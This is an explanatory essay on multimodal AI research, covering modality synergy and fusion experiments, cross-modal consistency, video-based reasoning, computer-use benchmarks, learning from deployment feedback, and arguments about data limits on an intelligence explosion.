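Chameleon, a native multimodal model from 2024, turns both text and images into discrete tokens. A tokenizer replaces each piece of an image with the closest entry in a fixed list, and the model predicts the next piece just as it predicts the next word. This replacement loses detail. If the list had 8,192 entries, each token would carry 13 bits, while the raw pixels of a 16 × 16 colour patch take up 6,144 bits.

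Transfusion, also from 2024, predicts text one token at a time but generates images by diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained a version of this design with the loss

L = L_text + 3 × L_image

To calculate L_image, the system mixes the encoded image z with random noise ε:

mixture = (1 − t) × ε + t × z

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The model sees the mixture and predicts z − ε, the direction from the noise to the image, and L_image is the squared error. Suppose that one number in the encoded image is 4, the noise is −2 and t is 0.5. The mixture is 1 and the right answer is 6, so a prediction of 5 gives an error of 1. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in 25 steps. With perfect predictions, each step would add 0.24, taking this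 number from −2 to 4.

A model can also use different weights for different modalities. Each Transformer layer contains attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. When Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward networks, perplexity on text (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) fell from 15.93 to 15.13. Switching from a VAE to SigLIP 2 made little difference to text but greatly improved the images.

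A mixture-of-experts model, which learns where to send each token, then reduced perplexity to 12.49 without using more FLOP. But the team's standard mixture-of-experts model had 13.5 billion parameters, compared with 2.3 billion for the model with two feed-forward networks, so most of this gain probably came from extra capacity, not from separating the modalities. Adding a dedicated expert for each modality to a mixture-of-experts model lowered perplexity by only about 0.1 per cent.

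The experts still specialised somewhat. Most handled mainly text, especially in the early layers, while later layers had more experts for images or for both. The model used largely the same experts to describe images as to generate them.

### Synergy and competition

Modalities can compete because they share the same weights, or help each other because something learned from one is useful for the other. In 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues added a term for this interaction to the scaling laws. In simplified form,

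joint loss = ½ × (text loss + image loss) + I

The two losses on the right come from separate models of the same size, each trained on one modality. The joint loss is the average for a single model trained on both datasets. A negative I means synergy, and a positive I means competition.

Suppose the separate models have losses of 2.0 on text and 3.0 on images, which average 2.5. The table gives three made-up results for a joint model.

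| Loss on text | Loss on images | Average | I | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.35 | −0.15 | Both improve |
| 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.65 | +0.15 | Both get worse |
| 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.35 | −0.15 | Images improve, text gets worse |

A negative term therefore doesn't guarantee that text improved. The joint model also gets as much training compute as the two separate models combined, so even in the first row, a lab that cared only about text might have done better by using the extra compute to train on more text.

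In the full formula, competition between modalities shrinks as models and datasets grow, so two modalities that interfere with each other in a small model could help each other in a large one.

### Joining the parts early or late

In 2025, Mustafa Shukor and colleagues compared early and late fusion in models trained from scratch and found no inherent advantage for late fusion, though it is convenient because it can reuse existing encoders and language models. Their models produced only text, and their scaling laws used one combined loss, so the laws don't show how text and images fared separately.

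Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaViL*, compared starting from random weights with starting from a finished language model, InternLM2, when data is limited. The model that started from random weights needed over ten times as much image-caption data to reach a similar loss, and it was still worse at describing images. But the comparison didn't count the text and compute that had gone into InternLM2. The model trained from scratch also had only captions to learn language from, so the result is weak evidence about training on plenty of text and images together. It still gives a lab that already has a language model a good reason to start from that model.

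The team did so with its own model, NaViL-2B, which it still calls native because the visual and language parts later train together. The model uses 2.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 500 million image-caption pairs, then on 185 million higher-quality examples. Its closest late-fusion rival, InternVL-2.5-2B, has the same language model, but its vision encoder was distilled from one with 6 billion parameters.

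On seven general tests of image understanding, NaViL-2B averaged 67.1 and the late-fusion model 67.0. The averages are this close only because of one test, MMVet, where NaViL-2B scored 78.3 and the late-fusion model 60.8. Without it, the late-fusion model would have led by 68.0 to 65.3. The late-fusion model also led by 76.5 to 75.1 on seven tests of answering questions about pictures and documents. Training the visual part jointly therefore nearly matched late fusion but didn't clearly improve on it. All 14 tests were visual, so they don't measure any effect on language.

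Tian and colleagues found one weakness in the common late-fusion practice of attaching the same encoder to language models of every size. When they combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion, larger language models benefited from larger encoders.

### Which data helps which task

Tong and colleagues didn't start from a language model, because it would have been hard to tell whether the model had learned something from images or already knew it. They did use the SigLIP 2 encoder, which had already learned from captioned images. Their standard model used 1.5 billion parameters for each token. They trained one copy on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of multimodal data.

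Adding video slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Adding captioned images made them slightly worse, and the team suspects that the captions were the cause, not the images. Synthetic captions, whose wording was the least like the web text, did more harm than captions collected from the web. On a collection of notes unlike the training text, all the multimodal models did worse relative to the text-only model than they had on web text.

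The multimodal models had processed twice as many tokens as the text-only model, so even matching it would not justify adding images if text were the only goal. Other experiments kept the total number of tokens equal. In one, a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, while others trained on 20 billion tokens of those questions and 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text. All three mixtures beat training on the questions alone. Since this included the mixture with plain text, the gain seems to have come from variety rather than from more visual data.

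The team found the same pattern when it trained a model to predict what a robot's camera would show after a movement. The model takes four frames and a movement written as ordinary text, then generates the next view. To plan a route, the system samples 120 possible sequences of eight movements, predicts the final view for each, and looks for a view that matches a picture of the goal. Training on 50 billion tokens of robot data and 50 billion of other data gave better routes than training on 100 billion tokens of robot data alone, and adding video helped most. In another test, with 200 billion tokens, performance was already close to its best when robot data made up only 1 per cent of the total.

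This supports the view of Yann LeCun, a senior author of the paper, that video can teach a model how the physical world behaves. In a demonstration, the model responded sensibly to "get out of the shadow!", a kind of command it had not been trained on. But predicting camera views is itself a visual task.

When the team varied the amounts of text and multimodal data from zero to 100 billion tokens each, adding text consistently improved image generation, while adding visual data barely affected text performance. Text helped partly because the image tests require pictures that match a written description, so a model that understands language better does better on them.

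The next table compares joint models with specialised ones at 10^21 FLOP. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Joint model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity, ordinary models | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Text perplexity, mixture-of-experts models | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| FID, ordinary models | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| FID, mixture-of-experts models | 39.2 | 39.8 |

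Joint training improved the images in both models. For text, it lowered the loss by about 0.02 in the ordinary model but raised it by about 0.02 in the mixture-of-experts model, a design that more and more language models use. If the 10^21 FLOP includes only the compute spent on the modality being tested, the joint models also had extra training, so the text results are less favourable to joint training than they look.

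### Why images may need more data

Tong and colleagues repeated the Chinchilla analysis separately for text and images. In ordinary models, the best number of text tokens grew as compute to the power 0.53, and the best number of image tokens as compute to the power 0.63. A hundredfold increase in compute would then be best divided as follows:

| Modality | Growth in parameters | Growth in tokens |
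|---|---|---|
| Text | 8.7x | 11x |
| Images | 5.5x | 18x |

A model has only one size, so a developer who chose the best amount of text for that size would have too few images, and the shortage would get worse as models grew. Between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, the ideal ratio of image data to text would rise 14-fold. Mixture-of-experts models had closer exponents, 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, which imply only about a fivefold rise by the same calculation.

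Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found very different exponents in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. In their mixture-of-experts models, the best number of training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.35 for text and 0.31 to 0.38 for multimodal data. These models learn to predict the words that accompany images but not to generate images. Vision's greater need for data may therefore come mostly from learning to generate images rather than understand them. The two teams' exponents also differ for plain text (0.59 against 0.35), so neither set is a safe guide to much larger models.

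### What images add to plain text

Wu's team, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, used a model design that makes the effect of images on language easier to isolate. Image patches go almost directly into the Transformer, with no pretrained encoder. The team trained models of six sizes, which use 71 million to 3 billion parameters per token, on 250 billion tokens of text plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of multimodal data.

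From the fitted scaling laws, Wu and colleagues calculated how much more total compute a multimodal model would need to match a text-only model's loss on text:

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute if multimodal data did nothing for text | Estimated extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The multimodal data helped with text, but less than more text would have. If the text-only model uses 100 units of compute, the multimodal model at the highest ratio uses about 90 on text and 27 on multimodal data. Those 27 units replace only 10 units of text training, so each is worth a bit more than a third of a unit of text training.

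Multimodal data includes text as well as images, and either could have helped. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training matched pairs of models on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. One model in each pair was trained with the real images, and the other with every image patch replaced by a blank. The text, the order of the data and the compute were identical.

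Loss on plain text differed by no more than 0.13 per cent at matched sizes and budgets. The pictures therefore seem to have contributed almost nothing to the earlier study's saving, which probably came from the words around them.

The pictures did help the models predict the words that accompanied them. As the compute used on multimodal data rose 24-fold, the disadvantage of models trained with blank images grew from about 3 to 8 per cent. This shows that larger training runs made better use of pictures, but a model answering a text-only question has no picture to use.

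### Whether the gains extend to reasoning

The next table gives average scores on 15 text benchmarks for the models with 3 billion active parameters. The text-only run comes from the earlier study. Both papers report the same scores for the model trained with images, so those scores apparently come from the same run.

| Training data | Score after 250 billion tokens in total | Score after 325 billion |
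|---|---|---|
| Text only | 45.4 | Not trained this far |
| Text and documents with blank images | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Text and documents with real images | 44.6 | 46.3 |

The model trained on real images scored about 0.6 points higher than the one trained on blanks, but training on blanks wasted compute that a lab could have used to train on text. After 250 billion tokens in total, when all three models had used about the same compute, the text-only model scored highest. On the earlier study's slightly broader set of 16 benchmarks, it led the multimodal model by 0.3 to 1.6 points at all ten checkpoints where the two had trained on the same total number of tokens. The multimodal model passed the text-only model's final score only at 275 billion tokens, after 10 per cent more training.

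The averages also don't show that the results on reasoning were mixed. By the end of training, the model trained on real images was better at coding and common sense than the one trained on blank images, but it scored lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (40.8 versus 45.0). Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Spatial reasoning is the best candidate for a real benefit. Wu and colleagues gave the models 15 tests that describe locations, routes, shapes or physical situations entirely in words. At the end of training, the model trained with real images scored 44.3 per cent and the blank-trained one scored 39.9. That 4.4-point gap was larger than the average across the 13 checkpoints during training, which was about 1.9 points, and at three of them the blank-trained model was very slightly ahead. The gains were most consistent in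 locating objects, following routes and planning.

One planning problem is to build a tower from ten blocks that start separately on a table. In its first answer, the blank-trained model placed three blocks and stopped, while the image-trained model completed all nine placements in the right order. Over all towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the image-trained model succeeded 16.6 per cent of the time and the blank-trained model 13.0 per cent. The image-trained model's plans were less often incomplete, but they broke the rules about twice as often, for example by trying to pick up a block that had another on top.

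The spatial benefit also seems to hold at equal compute, though the evidence is weaker. On a test of mazes and maps described in words, the earlier study reports that the multimodal model scored 41.9 per cent and the text-only model 36.0 after 250 billion tokens in total. But after 225 billion, the text-only model was ahead by 40.3 to 39.0. The multimodal model led by about two points on average across the ten matching checkpoints.

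These results suggest that training on images has narrow benefits. Images are necessary for visual tasks, probably help somewhat with spatial problems in words, and haven't improved reasoning in general. But Wu's largest run used roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Aghajanyan's formula allows for more synergy at larger scale, so frontier models could benefit more. Tong's, Tian's and Wu's teams did not include sound in their experiments' training data.

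More text looks like the better use of compute for a lab that still has unused text and cares mainly about language. A lab that had run out of new text would have to choose between training on images and training on the same text again, and neither of Wu's studies compared the two.

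## How well current models work across modalities

Many jobs mix text, images, sound and video. A model that moved easily between them could answer a spoken question about a video, draw a diagram and use it to solve a problem, or work out what "remove the chair that blocks the door" means before editing a photograph. It could also operate a computer or a robot. AI companies have systems that do parts of each of these jobs, but often use a different model for each part.

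### What the leading models accept and produce

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, accepts text and images but outputs only text. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists audio and video as unsupported. Tom's Guide's *Gemini 3.8 Flash has one major advantage over GPT-6 Astra* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't accept video either, while Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts text, images, audio, video and PDFs. Google says its newer Gemini 4 Neon can combine spreadsheets, charts, audio and video in a single context, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

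Google's models accept more kinds of input than its rivals' models do, but Google still has separate models for different kinds of output. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists models for images, speech, music, video and robots. The table gives details from that page, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* and the card for a robotics model from Google DeepMind (2026).

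| Model | Accepts | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Text, images | Text |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | Text, images, audio, video | Text |

Omni Flash comes closest to a single model for everything. Google describes it as a transformer with native support for all four kinds of input, but also says it combines Gemini with Google's "generative media models". It is therefore unclear whether the same network generates the video. The sequence of models is public for Veo 3, an older Google video model. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that a language model rewrites each request before Veo 3 generates anything.

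A developer could get Astra to answer a spoken question about a video by sending it a transcript of the speech and still frames from the video. Astra would miss anything the transcript and frames left out, such as a speaker's tone or a noise off camera. Gemini 3 Pro could take the recording directly, but another model would have to read its answer aloud.

### Long video and sound

By default, Gemini reads video at one frame a second, according to Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*. An event that lasts a fifth of a second therefore has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a frame the model sees. If the model read 24 frames a second at 256 tokens each, less than three minutes of video would fill a million-token context window.

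Google's newer method lets the model search the video instead. The model scans the frames, sound and transcript, then inspects the most promising parts more closely. Google says this improves counting and lets the model find moments to within a fraction of a second. It should work best for questions that indicate where to look, such as "What does the goalkeeper do after the second goal?", rather than open-ended ones like "Does anything unusual happen?"

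A model that understands speech may still be poor at other sounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did much worse on questions about videos with music than on questions about videos with speech.

### The same question as text and as a picture

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models answered a question the same way when it was presented as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. A model that joined its modalities perfectly would give the same answer each time. The experiment counted only questions that a model had transcribed correctly from the image, so misreading shouldn't explain the differences.

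Most questions came from published tests, including MMLU. The researchers also wrote new sets of equations, such as A + B = 7 and A − B = 3, which no model could have seen in training. The consistency score is the share of all questions that a model answered the same way in all three formats.

| Model | Consistency | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | New equations, text | New equations, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
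| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 85.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 75.8% | 77.6% | 72.2% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 84.4% | 77.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% | 42.7% | 49.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 47.0% | 31.4% | 13.3% | 17.3% |

A model can be more inconsistent across formats than the difference in accuracy suggests, because it may fail on different questions in each. Haiku's two MMLU scores are only 5 points apart, but it could have answered anywhere from 5 to 25 per cent of the questions correctly in only one format.

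Low consistency can also come from low ability, since a model that can't solve an equation may guess a different number each time. The researchers therefore separately analysed the questions that a model got right in at least one format. GPT-5-mini failed 8.7 per cent of these in another format, and Phi-4 failed 82.3 per cent.

Van Sprang's team concludes that models inherently work better with text. The results on equations support this only weakly, because six of the 15 models did better when the equations were given as images, two of them by a tiny margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of those six, scored 79.4 per cent on mathematical word problems given as text and 50.5 per cent when they were given as images. The size and even the direction of the gap seem to depend on the task.

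Asking models to transcribe the image before answering helped some and made others worse. In another test with ten versions of each image, colour and resolution affected the answers even when the text remained legible, but the font made little difference.

These differences matter for a proposal to save compute by feeding long documents to a model as images. DeepSeek's researchers found that one image token could replace ten text tokens with 97 per cent of the text still readable. But a model that can read a page this way may reason about it less well than about the original text.

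The cause is still uncertain. Models were more consistent when their internal representations of a text and its picture were more alike. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) objects that such comparisons use the whole representation, including parts irrelevant to the answer. The 15 models were mostly small or inexpensive ones from 2025, so their scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

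### Solving a puzzle by generating a video

Wiedemer's team at Google DeepMind thinks generating video can be a form of reasoning, much as writing out intermediate steps is for a language model. In one test, the team gave Veo 3 a picture of a maze and told it to slide a red circle to a green one without crossing any walls. Each frame moves the circle a little, so the finished video is a step-by-step solution.

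Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of the 5 × 5 mazes, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2. A maze counted as solved if any of ten videos was correct. If the mazes were all equally hard, Veo 3 could have reached 78 per cent by getting about one video in seven right. Ten attempts are reasonable when a program can check the path, but most people wouldn't want to watch ten videos to find a correct one.

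Models didn't always need to generate the steps to solve a maze. Nano Banana, Google's image-editing model, did at least as well as Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, although it failed on all the irregular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with text characters but fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes. It generally struggled when given a maze as an image, another case of a problem being harder for a model as a picture than as text.

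The team also reports 62 less formal tests, from sorting numbers to simulating objects that float. It judged the videos itself and counted one success in 12 attempts as a sign that Veo 3 had an ability. The language model that rewrites requests probably solved some of the puzzles, including the Sudokus. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the image alone, so the results on those tasks are better evidence of the video model's own abilities.

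Veo 3 was also a somewhat unreliable image editor. In a test of 30 edits, such as turning a fire hydrant red, it preserved details well but tended to move the camera or animate people unprompted. It did far better than Nano Banana at completing symmetrical patterns, an editing task that relies more on reasoning, but the wording of the request changed its success rate by up to 64 percentage points.

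These results show that a video model can sometimes solve visual problems it wasn't trained for, which is much weaker than reliable reasoning. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) introduced the MME-CoF benchmark to test zero-shot reasoning in video models, which it noted researchers had rarely explored.

### Whether drawing helps a model understand

Veo 3 gives its answer as a video, but models that can both interpret and generate images could in principle also draw to work out an answer, as a student does with a diagram. However, *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared over 30 models and found that drawing before answering typically lowered their scores, often because mistakes in the drawing carried over into the answer. The models that could draw also generally did worse on standard tests of understanding than the image-reading models they were based on.

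Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* They gave models six kinds of puzzle, including mazes and sliding blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the solution. In the most successful version, the model first drew a grid with coordinates over the puzzle.

A model could fail because it drew the grid badly or because it couldn't use a good one. To tell these apart, Zhu and colleagues also gave models a correct grid. The table shows the maze results for two models that read images. These results apparently count only the shortest possible solutions.

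| Model | Difficulty | Reasoning in text only | With a correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Easy | 5% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Medium | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Easy | 25% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Medium | 0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hard | 0% | 6% |

The same grid helped the newer model much more than the older model. Most of the open models that can draw scored close to zero even with a correct grid, so their main weakness was in understanding pictures, and better drawing alone wouldn't have helped them much. Their own drawings produced some gains on easy puzzles, but the gains became unreliable as the puzzles got harder.

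Better drawing could make a model's answers worse for a while. Zhu and colleagues found that only accurate pictures helped the model, while irrelevant ones mostly acted as noise and plausible but wrong ones misled it.

Zhu's team also found a flaw in some earlier tests, in which a model drew the new state of the puzzle after every move. The tests stopped after the number of moves in the shortest solution, which in effect signaled to the model that it had finished. Once the team removed this hint, drawing a single grid at the start was more reliable than drawing every step.

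Learning to generate images during training might improve a model's understanding, even if it generates no images when it answers, but the evidence is mixed. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), training on both skills improved understanding but made the generated images worse when the two skills shared all their weights. When text and images had separate weights, training on both made understanding worse but improved the generated images.

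*Wan-Image* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model built on Alibaba's Qwen-VL that can also generate images. The new model beat Qwen-VL on image understanding by 1.6 points when answering directly and by 5.4 points when reasoning first. However, it also did well on text-only tests of mathematics and science, so the gains may come from further training in general rather than from learning to generate images.

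A model can also learn to draw something that it can't reliably describe, a problem known as "modal aphasia". *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) discusses earlier experiments on it. After training on pictures of a new company logo, for instance, a model might draw the logo accurately but give the wrong colours when asked about it in words.

### Working on a screen

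OpenAI says in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 simulated minutes a task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes.

The benchmark has 108 office tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that an agent needs more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. The 1.6-hour figure measures only time, so it doesn't show whether Astra makes more mistakes than a person would.

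OSWorld 2.0 can be scored in two ways, which *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines. Partial accuracy gives credit for the parts of a task that an agent gets right, while binary accuracy counts only tasks with a perfect score. The following made-up agents show how much this matters over ten tasks:

| Agent | What it does | Partial accuracy | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finishes seven tasks and gets nowhere on three | 70% | 70% |
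| B | Gets 70 per cent of the way through every task | 70% | 0% |

OpenAI's figures are probably partial scores, since partial credit was one of the main changes from the original benchmark. If so, they don't mean that Astra finishes nearly three-quarters of the tasks. They also aren't comparable with the 65–70 per cent that Amodei cited in February 2026, which was for the original OSWorld, where scoring was all-or-nothing.

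For many jobs, binary accuracy is the more useful measure. A tax return that is 90 per cent correct, for example, could still get its owner into trouble. OpenAI's announcement includes a demonstration of Astra filling in Form 1040, the American income tax return. This is close to the "Go do my taxes" test that Douglas and Bricken set for the end of 2026, but one demonstration is little evidence of reliability.

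A high score on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't necessarily show that a model is good at reading screens. The benchmark's main baselines mostly use the mouse and keyboard, but the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can also run text commands. An agent that edits a spreadsheet with a script may barely need to look at the screen.

Poor vision is only one reason computer-use agents fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes agents that identify the right button but click slightly beside it. It also lists failures on OSWorld 2.0 that have little to do with vision, such as losing track of a constraint or not checking the finished work.

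Newer models were still improving in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, where agents use professional software through both the screen and text commands. These scores also include partial credit. Astra's result covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. Those nine tasks make up 7 per cent of the test, so their exclusion could account for some of the gap.

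### From video to robots

Robots are a harder test because a mistake changes the physical situation the model faces next. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which Google built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, interprets video and sound and reasons about space, but it produces only text, which another system has to turn into movements of the robot's joints.

World models could help with this step by predicting what each movement would do. Veo 3 can generate plausible videos of objects floating, falling through air and burning, and of hands rolling a burrito. But Wiedemer and colleagues didn't test real robots, and a video can look convincing even if the weight of the filling or the grip of the fingers is wrong. A robot that rolled burritos in an unfamiliar kitchen, with ingredients it had never handled, would be much stronger evidence that a model had learned how the physical world works.

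## Whether deployment experience and video could replace scarce text

If labs run out of new public text, they will still have large amounts of data from deployment and video. Every job a deployed model does leaves a record of what it tried and how the user responded, and video shows things that people rarely write down. Both take compute to use, so neither obviously helps a lab that is also short of chips.

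### Turning use into training data

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that labs use 30 to 50 per cent of their compute to run models for users. He thinks labs are wasting the chance for models to learn from this use, because only real work shows what users want and where models fail.

Cursor already trains its coding model, Composer, on users' interactions with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs coding tests and releases the new version. In a trial with live users, people kept the code that Composer 1.5 wrote 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

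Cursor reports larger changes for Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the higher rate came mostly from making fewer suggestions that users would have rejected.

Beren Millidge suggested a broader version to Patel, in which agents do different jobs and a central "hive mind" model periodically learns from all of them. Suppose each copy of a bookkeeping assistant does 20 jobs a day. Some lessons come up often, while others are rare, such as the fact that one bank swaps two columns in its statements. The table shows how often each lesson would reach the central model.

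| How common the lesson is | One copy | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 100 | Every 5 days | 200 times a day | 200,000 times a day |
| 1 job in 100,000 | Every 14 years | Every 5 days | 200 times a day |
| 1 job in 10 million | Every 1,370 years | Every 500 days | Twice a day |

With a thousand copies, the shared model would encounter problems that a human bookkeeper might see once in a career. Going from a thousand copies to a million adds a great deal to what it learns about very rare problems, and almost nothing on common ones. The value of the extra copies therefore depends on how much of the job consists of rare problems.

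### Merging, privacy and feedback

The example assumes that the model can learn from very few encounters, since a thousand copies would see the bank's swapped columns only 73 times a year. Patel points out that weight updates need far more examples than in-context learning, and that Tab learns a single task from over 400 million requests a day.

It also assumes that a lesson from one user applies to the others. The swapped columns affect all of that bank's customers, but a client who books travel under marketing teaches the assistant only about that client. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) focuses on this problem. One reply from a user can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

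Privacy is another obstacle to learning from deployment. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the model works in the user's environment but all the training happens on a server, so the records have to leave that environment. Many companies wouldn't allow that. A lab could train a separate model for each company, but then the model at a firm running 50 copies would learn only from those 50.

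Poor feedback may be the hardest of these problems. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small Qwen models every night on their own attempts at tasks, mostly in a simulated online shop. A judge chose which attempts to use. When the judge was given the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

Real systems often have only the user's reaction as evidence of whether they succeeded, and politeness can hide a failure. In one experiment, a judge that read users' reactions counted remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as signs of success. Three of the five models learned from one to three of these misjudged failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day, and never recovered. With a stricter judge, four of the five models stayed at 53 to 60 points for two weeks, but the judge accepted so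 few lessons that these four had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60.

On held-out reactions, the stricter judge wrongly accepted about 3 per cent and recognised 44 per cent of the real approvals. If a judge accepted failed and successful attempts at those same rates, a model that succeeded at 20 of its 100 tasks would have about 9 successes and 2.4 failures accepted, so about a fifth of the accepted attempts would be bad examples to learn from. If the model succeeded at 80, under 2 per cent would be bad. Learning from users is therefore riskiest when a model is still poor at the job, which is also when new experience would be most valuable.

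Users' reactions can't show whether an agent succeeded when the users don't know themselves. In a customer-service test, 80 per cent of the accepted lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

Kongsilp's single-author study used simulated users, and its shopping models mainly learned to complete a purchase, not to choose better products. Larger models might also be better at judging their own work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports a better result with real conversations. Its self-distillation method compares the model's original answer with the answer it would have given after seeing the user's next message. The method improved instruction-following on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities, but the paper doesn't show what months of repeated updates would do.

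### Forethought's case that data won't stop progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers four ways in which data could run short. It is mainly about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers rapidly improve AI software on a nearly fixed stock of chips.

Today's algorithms might need millions of recorded examples of each job. Forethought expects AI researchers to invent algorithms that learn as efficiently as people do, and thinks these would also work for real jobs. The AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly. An AI that learned as efficiently as people do could then be trained on recordings from a thousand people in each job. If they recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would provide 300 years of experience in four months.

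AlphaZero is an awkward example of learning from experience, because chess and Go have exact rules and a computer can play them millions of times. Patel argues that most jobs aren't like this. Winning a court case or building a business can take months or years, and nobody can rerun either one a thousand times to see which decision mattered.

Companies might also refuse to share their data. Forethought replies that AI firms could pay very high prices or promise to use each company's data only in that company's own model. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

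AI has improved while datasets grew exponentially, and that growth can't continue. Forethought responds that better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments. It concedes that if some advances work only in larger training runs, holding compute fixed could "very plausibly" block an intelligence explosion. Forethought treats this as a compute limit, but it says those advances need more data too, so a lab with unlimited chips and no new data could run into the same problem.

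Labs now improve their data by filtering human work and paying experts for more. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to produce better examples than theirs itself. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and because a model can write a better example by thinking for longer. It expects progress to slow once, when AI passes human level, and then to keep accelerating.

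**New methods that nobody has written about.** Models learn about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If AI researchers invent its successor, no comparable material will exist, so the next models may understand their own field less well than the previous ones did. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing material, though this would take resources, or learn from less of it.

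The weakest step is assuming that these handicaps stay about the same size. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months without them.

| Improvement | No handicap | Always 50% longer | 1.5, then 3, then 6 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |

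As Forethought says, progress still accelerates if the handicap stays constant. But the handicap could grow and cancel the acceleration if answers become harder to check as problems move further beyond human knowledge.

The title also overstates what the argument shows about the near future. Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the first step, automating AI research, because labs have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try.

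Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides of the question. They also point out that if AI raises economic output, some of the extra money could pay for collecting more data.

### Experience against synthetic data

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed would rather have agents learn from acting in the world than from synthetic data, because any simulation leaves out most of the world. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* quotes Sutton as saying "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds".

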